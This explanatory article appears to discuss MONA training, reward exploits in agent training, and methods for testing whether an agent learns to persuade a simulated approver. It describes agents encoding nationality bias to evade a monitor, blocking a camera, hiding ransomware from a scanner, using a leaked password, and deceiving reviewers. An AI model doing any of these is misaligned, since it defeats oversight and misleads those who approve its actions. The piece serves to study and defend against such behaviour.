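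The second environment is closer to persuasion because the agent's wording influences a later decision. Gemini summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. Another model penalized summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

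In five runs with each method, the MONA agents came close to this limit. The ordinary agents exceeded it, and the monitor almost never penalized them. They had learned to summarize the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward stayed about the same.

A revision of the paper three months later added two findings relevant to persuasion. In one experiment, the agent conveyed nationality through tone even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. They suspect that Gemini's earlier training made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. An agent may therefore learn subtle pressure even if nobody penalizes the obvious kind. The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in ordinary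 training, much of the exploit worked on this copy too, so the agent was swaying a reader that had never learned its hints. Later, the exploit depended more on the agent's own ability to read those hints.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The researchers computed the forecasts from a policy that pushed in only one box, and added different amounts of random noise to simulate worse overseers.

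With accurate forecasts and no credit for later rewards, the agent learned to push in one box. When it was also given credit for rewards further ahead, it learned to block the camera. Noisy forecasts made the task harder to learn, and the agent then needed credit for some later rewards. Even with a lot of noise, some settings produced good performance without the exploit. The accurate forecasts came from a policy that already did what the designers wanted, so the game tests what a good overseer can achieve but not how to get one.

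One set of runs also started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA taught it the intended behaviour instead, in about as many steps as a new agent needed. An agent that already pleads with managers might likewise unlearn the habit if the overseer scored pleading low, whereas fixed rules would not correct it.

Another experiment couldn't test MONA because ordinary training produced no stable exploit for it to prevent. Pairs of agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. The agents tried this now and then, and earned more when they did, but they always went back to competitive bidding.

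### Keeping the overseer apart from the manager

MONA is meant to prevent exploits that take several steps. If the simulated manager is also the overseer, persuading it becomes a one-step exploit. If the manager's answer is the score, every grant earns reward directly, which raises the gain from persuasion in unentitled episodes from 0.20 to 0.50. Training would then teach the agent to persuade the manager sooner.

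Using copies of the same model as manager and overseer adds little protection if both read only the agent's plea, because wording that convinces one will often convince the other. Like a hardened approver, the overseer needs records that the agent can't alter. It should also judge whether an agent in this position should have sent the message, and leave the decision to grant access to the manager. It is important to hide that decision from the overseer, because a grant would look like evidence that the request was reasonable.

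A separate overseer still has to evaluate what the agent wrote. *MONA* lets developers ask the agent to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but warns that this can make single-step exploits more likely. Developers can withhold the explanation or harden the overseer as they would an approver. The overseer has more time than the manager, who must answer while the agent waits. It can wait until the episode has ended and check every claim in the request before scoring it. The paper suggests that developers could even commission research projects to produce forecasts for training.

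### Where one step ends

In *MONA*, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to, so a request for access is a complete step and the manager's answer comes after it. But developers can choose larger steps, such as letting the agent write one script that sends the request, waits for the answer and corrects the charges. The success of the repair would then be part of that step's immediate reward, and a persuasive request would again earn 0.20 more than a plain one.

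The paper advises developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm. A single dialogue turn or web request is often a natural unit. For very capable agents, the safe size may be small and hard to determine.

Developers can also choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which each action gets credit for the rewards of the next few steps plus a forecast at the end of that window. The window has to end before the manager answers at step 2, unless the overseer marks down access that the agent should not have. With a window of three or four steps, the overseer would make its forecast long before the repair succeeds at step 10, but after the manager has granted or refused access. If it forecast the chances of success accurately, persuasion would regain its original value of 0.20.

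The same problem arises if the overseer sees the immediate result of each action. Seeing the result is often useful, for instance when an agent clicks a link and lands on the wrong page. But when the action is a request, the result is the manager's answer.

How far ahead an agent can safely learn from rewards depends on the exploit. In a variant of Camera Dropbox, the number of boxes the agent needed to block the camera varied from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could learn from rewards without discovering the exploit. Developers usually don't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes, so they have to guess low. Persuading a manager may take a single message, which leaves almost no room to learn from later rewards.

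### Forecasts that bring the outcome back

The forecast also has to be independent of what happens after the action. The researchers tested a shortcut in the loan environment. A frozen copy of a model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the forecast. The agent in training took no later step that could benefit, but it soon learned to slant its summaries by nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed the slant.

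The frozen model plays much the same role as a simulated manager, although this experiment has no permissions. It reads the agent's text and makes a decision, and the agent earns more reward when the text moves that decision the right way. If developers scored a request by playing out the manager's answer and letting another model finish the repair, a persuasive request would score higher for the same reason.

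*MONA* lists six ways to make a forecast, roughly from safest to least safe. The second column applies each to an unentitled request in the billing example.

| How the overseer makes the forecast | Does persuading the manager raise it? |
|---|---|
| It predicts how it would finish the task itself, and whether the request would help | No, if it would not use improper access |
| It predicts how useful the request is, without seeing what the agent does next | No, if it judges by the company's rules |
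| It relies on a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market | Yes, if the forecaster knows that the manager gives way |
| It finishes the task itself in a simulation | Yes, if the simulation includes the manager's answer |
| It lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Yes, if the simulation includes the manager's answer |
| It waits for the real result | Yes, as in ordinary training |

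The prediction market is a problem because its forecasts can be accurate enough to reward persuasion. Without seeing any outcomes, traders who knew the manager's habits would expect an unentitled agent to succeed 74% of the time after a persuasive request and 54% of the time after a plain one. Training the agent on these forecasts would restore the full 0.20 gain from persuasion.

One of the paper's proofs leads to the same conclusion. If the forecasts come from the policy that earns the most reward in an environment, MONA produces a policy that earns just as much. In the billing environment, the policy that earns the most reward pleads with the manager. The overseer therefore has to forecast something other than the environment's reward, such as how useful a request would be if the manager followed the rules. An unentitled request would then be worth 0.50, the same as silence, and an entitled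 one 0.90. To make this estimate, the overseer has to know which requests the rules allow.

### A later test with a learned overseer

Only one later test of MONA appears to have been published, and it uses the camera game again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares the original researchers' released results with those of a pilot in which the overseer learned to make its own forecasts.

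| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact forecasts | MONA, best run with learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the blocked camera | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did what the designers intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the game in which the program calculates the value of each action in a table.

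The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the exploit. The score was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the classifiers learned from 512 examples.

A pilot this small provides very little evidence about safety. Games can last 50 steps, so 1,536 steps are enough for only about 31 full-length games, and most settings had only one run. In about 88% of its attempts, the agent neither completed the task as intended nor exploited the camera. An agent that can barely push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence that the exploit requires. Heath notes that the overseer may have been too weak to teach the agent anything, and that longer training could produce either competence or the exploit.

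Even a longer pilot would have left open whether MONA works when the overseer can't recognize exploits at all, as it is meant to, because one of the classifiers learned from labeled examples of the exploit. An overseer for permission requests could use labeled examples too, since developers know many of the ways an agent might plead. But a test with such an overseer would not show whether MONA stops forms of persuasion nobody has thought of.

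### Strategies the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably have scored it low, but the move later turned out to be brilliant.

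A billing agent could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it suspects that an outdated exchange-rate table is causing wrong charges, and asks to read the finance team's files. The overseer doesn't see the connection and gives the request a low score. Ordinary training would eventually reinforce the request if the repair succeeded, but MONA doesn't reward a step for later success, so the agent learns not to ask. The agent could explain its suspicion, but an overseer that accepts explanations also gives the agent a chance to persuade it.

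The agent isn't necessarily limited to what the overseer could do, because judging a proposal is usually easier than coming up with one. The paper proves a modest version of this claim, that an agent that always picks the action with the best total score does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts accurately describe how well the expert would do after each possible action. In the programming environment, the MONA agents also improved on the held-out tests, although part of their reward came from running the code.

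These forecasts take computing time. If each conversation in the MUA-RL run had ten steps, MONA would need 330,000 forecasts instead of 33,000 checks of the final result. A careful overseer that looked up records for every step could use more computing time than the agent it was training.

### The dispute over using it

The MONA researchers did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, and their revision that spring kept this advice. They expected that developers could notice exploits and correct the rewards before the exploits caused catastrophic harm, and they recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch every one.

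The MONA paper argues for preparing the method early because monitoring can fail once training rewards the agent for evading it. In the paper's example, an agent discovers it can make money by sending ransomware, and a monitor scans its outgoing code. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no reason to do this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer. Similarly, an agent trained with MONA would earn no reward for access it won by disguising a plea to evade a persuasion detector.

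Critics doubt that companies would ever find a good time to adopt MONA. If developers can see a long-term exploit, they can correct the reward and keep the performance they would lose under MONA, and if they can't see one, they have little evidence that the loss is worthwhile. This objection is strong as long as hidden exploits remain hypothetical, but it would weaken if developers kept finding multi-step exploits in deployed systems long after training, because they would then have reason to expect that they had missed others.

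Another objection, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised in 2020, is that an agent trained myopically could still learn to pursue long-term aims. *MONA* accepts that its method can't rule this out, and claims only to remove the incentive that reinforcement learning adds. A billing agent that cared about finishing repairs could reason that access would help and plead for it, even though getting access had never earned it any reward.

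Evidence since 2025 has made exploits in general harder to dismiss. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites outside evaluations that found reward hacking in leading tool-using reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3. It also cites research in which reward hacking coincided with deception and acts resembling sabotage under some conditions. But evaluators noticed these exploits, so this evidence doesn't settle the critics' question about exploits that nobody can see.

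Shah and Farquhar (2026), who both worked on MONA, report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind now focuses more on getting its work into production. No published experiment appears to have tried MONA on language-model agents with longer tasks, so the evidence for language models is still limited to the two environments with two steps each.

The researchers' own advice favors simpler methods for permission requests in a simulated company, because developers can usually identify improper grants and so can use an entitlement gate or fixed rules. MONA is more useful when the agent may influence the manager in ways that no label covers, such as flattery several steps before a request.

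Developers could use forecasts only for the agent's messages to the manager and keep ordinary outcome reward for the repair. With one such message in each ten-step episode, they would need a tenth as many forecasts, and the agent could still discover unexpected ways to fix the charges. But success would again reinforce everything else the agent wrote, so if the manager can read the job record or the comments in the agent's code, the agent could learn to persuade the manager there instead.

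## Testing whether persuasion still pays

A developer who has used one of these designs still has to check whether persuasion earns the trained agent any reward. The reward gain from persuasion is (p1 − p0) × (V1 − V0), where the first factor is how much persuasion changes the chance that the approver grants permission, and the second is the value of that permission. The developer can measure the two factors separately.

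### Swapping the message

To measure the first factor, the developer runs the trained agent until it makes an escalation request and saves the state at that point. One copy continues with the agent's own message. In the other, the developer replaces that message with a plain request for the same permission, including every true fact relevant to the rules. The approver answers both, and the difference in grant rates over many episodes estimates p1 − p0. Comparing the agent's own forceful and plain requests would be less reliable, because the agent may plead hardest in the most difficult cases.

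A program or a separate model should write the plain message from the environment's records. If the plain message left out a true fact, such as that the form rejects this type of error, the test would count the effect of information as persuasion. If it repeated a false claim from the agent's message, the test would not measure the effect of the lie. Both copies must also allow the same number of attempts. A manager that grants 10% of plain requests, deciding each one independently, would grant at least one request out of four 34% of the time without any persuasion.

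Replacing only the request with a plain version doesn't measure the effect of flattery from earlier in the episode. To measure that as well, the developer has to replay the whole conversation with plain messages.

For the second factor, the developer starts from the same saved states, grants the permission in one copy of each and refuses it in the other, and lets the agent finish. The difference in average reward is V1 − V0. The reward measured must be the reward that training credits to the request. Under an entitlement gate, success after an improper grant counts as 0. Under MONA, the developer would give both messages to the overseer and compare its forecasts.

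It is worth running the same tests on the model from before reinforcement learning, because only this comparison shows how much training added.

### How many episodes the test needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of episodes in each arm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] ÷ (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the hardened billing manager, who grants 15% of persuasive unentitled requests and 10% of plain ones, n is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 episodes per arm. Detecting a difference between 12% and 10% would take about 3,800 episodes per arm.

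Measuring the grant rate takes far fewer episodes than measuring reward directly. With the hardened manager, persuasion raises expected reward by only 0.02, and detecting that difference would take about 9,700 episodes per arm.

The formula assumes independent episodes, so ten answers from each of 68 saved states provide less information than one answer from each of 680. Finding no difference also doesn't rule out a small one. If the manager granted exactly 10% in both arms of 680 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points.

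### Why grants and reward can mislead

Suppose four agents each attempt 100 unentitled and 100 entitled billing episodes with the original manager. The shared folder again contains a database password that works 70% of the time.

| Agent | Average reward | Improper grants | Share of requests that were entitled | Share of entitled cases in which it asked | Times it took access without permission |
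|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleads every time | 0.80 | 60 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Uses the password every time | 0.72 | 0 | No requests | 0% | 140 |
| Asks plainly, only when entitled | 0.62 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never asks | 0.30 | 0 | No requests | 0% | 0 |

The agent that behaves best earns only the third-highest reward. Counting improper grants would identify the agent that pleads but would not distinguish between the other three, so a fall in that count during training may only mean that the agent has stopped asking or has found the password.

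The share of requests that were entitled is the agent's precision, and the share of entitled cases in which it asked is its recall. Trinh and colleagues use the same two measures for questions about missing information and combine them in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers 80% of the missing details by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. The score therefore penalizes indiscriminate asking, but agents with similar scores can make different kinds of mistakes. On programming tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 33.2%, asking mostly relevant questions but finding only 23.5% of the missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%, finding 34.6% of the details but asking mostly irrelevant questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, found that a separate phase for questions raised recall and task success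 but lowered precision. Developers should therefore report both precision and recall.

They should also test pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent is entitled, for example by changing its department. Pochampally found that a crude keyword rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature. An agent could similarly get good average scores by asking whenever a task mentions billing, without checking its department.

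To count actions taken without permission, the developer has to search the log of tool calls, whether or not the agent made a request. For each test case, Zhang and colleagues list the actions the user did not authorise. Taking any of them counts as a violation, even if the agent completes the task. ToolPrivBench counts needless use of powerful tools in a similar way. According to Pochampally, the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under an attacker's planted instructions. Test episodes should therefore include everyday difficulties, such as a form that keeps failing.

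### Approvers the agent has not met

A held-out approver is one the agent didn't train with. If persuasion works on both the manager used in training and held-out ones, the agent has learned something general. If it works only on the manager used in training, the agent has probably learned that manager's quirks. One of LOGIGEN's agents showed a similar pattern, doing well with its training simulator and worse with another model.

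The developer should repeat the message swap with each held-out approver, because raw grant rates also depend on how strict each approver is. The choice of simulator alone can change results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same customer-service agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did.

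### Agents told to persuade

No published study appears to have run the message swap on an agent trained with a simulated approver. The closest large experiment, by Smith, Guo and colleagues (*Inter-Agent Influence*, November 2026), changed the agent's instructions instead. Six leading models played the agent, and three others or copies of them played the reviewer. The agent sought approval for a product feature that broke a privacy policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan.

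In baseline runs, the agent presented its case neutrally and accepted the answer. In persuasion runs, it was instructed to do whatever it took to persuade the reviewer to approve, without inventing facts. In other runs, it was instructed to deceive or threaten the reviewer. Each combination of models and scenario had about 100 runs per condition.

Reviewers approved about 8% of requests at baseline. Telling the agent to persuade raised approval by 18.9 percentage points across all runs, and by 17.7 points among runs where the agent tried to persuade and broke none of the rules. Telling it to deceive raised approval by 31.2 points across all runs.

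The agents often ignored the ban on inventing facts. In the persuasion condition, 57% of runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline, and these runs produced 62% of the approvals. The 18.9-point difference therefore measures the effect of telling an agent to persuade, including the effect of its false claims. The 17.7-point difference excludes runs with false claims, but selecting runs by what the agent did makes the two groups less comparable.

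Neither figure is a clean estimate of p1 − p0, because reviewers had more chances to approve in the persuasion runs. Those runs continued after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the first decision. Every request also deserved rejection, so the study can't show how persuasion affects requests that deserve approval.

The experiment shows that current models can be poor at resisting an agent that sets out to persuade them, but not that outcome reward would teach an agent to persuade. A developer could add a similar condition to the message swap by telling the trained agent to persuade the approver. If the approver gave in much more often than it did to the agent's usual messages, the agent might still learn to persuade it with further training.

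### When the average hides the gain

Smith and colleagues also had pairs of agents negotiate a meeting time for two people. Each person's favourite slot was bad for the other, and exactly one slot suited both. The persuading agent scored 1 for its own side's favourite, 0.5 for an acceptable slot, and 0 for a bad slot or no meeting.

Agents told to persuade won their favourite slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline. But 34.9% of their runs ended with no deal, which never happened at baseline. The average score barely changed, from 0.511 to 0.506.

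Most of the failed negotiations were with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It offered a compromise in 94% of persuasion runs, but the persuading agent usually held out for its favourite option, and 62% of these negotiations ended without a deal. The average score against it fell from 0.5 to about 0.2, and persuasion lowered scores for five of the six models that tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the other two models as targets, persuasion raised scores in seven of twelve pairs.

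This is partly because the prompt told the agent to hold its preferred slot unless the situation really changed. An agent trained on the score could learn to accept Claude Sonnet 4.6's compromise and keep pressing the other two. Persuasion would then earn reward, although the average in this experiment suggests that it does not.

Persuasion is even easier to miss when it targets only a few managers. Suppose a billing agent, like Williams and colleagues' chatbot, learns to target only the most susceptible 2% of managers. It raises their grant rate for unentitled requests from 10% to 60% and asks everyone else plainly. The overall rate rises from 10% to 11%, which would take about 14,700 episodes per arm to detect. If the developer knew which managers were susceptible, about a dozen episodes per arm with them might be enough.

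Developers should therefore include many lenient managers in the test and report results for each type. Splitting the results makes small differences harder to detect. After correcting for 216 comparisons, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more in their smallest groups, which had 100 runs per arm. Developers can also compare the agent's messages to different managers. If the agent pleads with some and asks others plainly, developers can look for how the two groups differ, including in traits they had not thought to vary.

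An agent can also persuade outside the request. In another of Smith and colleagues' experiments, two research agents shared a forum, and one had secret instructions to draw the other away from its topic. It could do this only through its posts, yet the other agent changed direction 21.4 percentage points more often than at baseline. In a pilot with one pair of models, the other agent changed direction in 20% of 15 eight-turn runs and 64% of 207 sixteen-turn runs. A short test that replaces only the request could miss an agent that influences its manager through notes in the job record.

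### Real people

An agent may also behave differently with people, or persuade them more or less easily than it persuades models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same agent. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were more uniformly polite than the people, volunteered more information and used less accusing language. Prompting one simulator with these findings made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

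The people also disagreed with the automatic reward. They judged that 33% of the conversations that earned full reward were failures or only partial successes, and that 70.6% of those that earned no reward were successes.

Simulators are less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success with real and simulated customers at each level of task difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of standard English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

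*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured persuasion, which neither experiment above did. It used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. The study paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts and had eight models play the original posters. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some rejected too many of the arguments that had worked on people, and others accepted too many that had not. Confident language and new ideas swayed people more, while the models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility.

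The models also agreed with one another considerably more than with people. So several held-out models can all reject a plea that would persuade a person, or all accept one that would not. These results come from arguments about opinions rather than requests for access, but they give no reason to treat agreement among models as evidence of how people would respond.

People also differ from one another. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an AI assistant could share (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*). A model predicted their individual decisions with 66.9% accuracy without any of their earlier decisions to learn from, and 85.1% overall. A single simulated manager is therefore a poor substitute for a range of real ones, even when the agent isn't trying to persuade anyone.

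Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then checking a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. The message swap suits the human check well because people can judge saved requests without waiting for an agent. Two arms of 680 requests each would need 68 people making 20 decisions each, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Each person should see only one version of a request. Some sessions should be much longer, because the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start.
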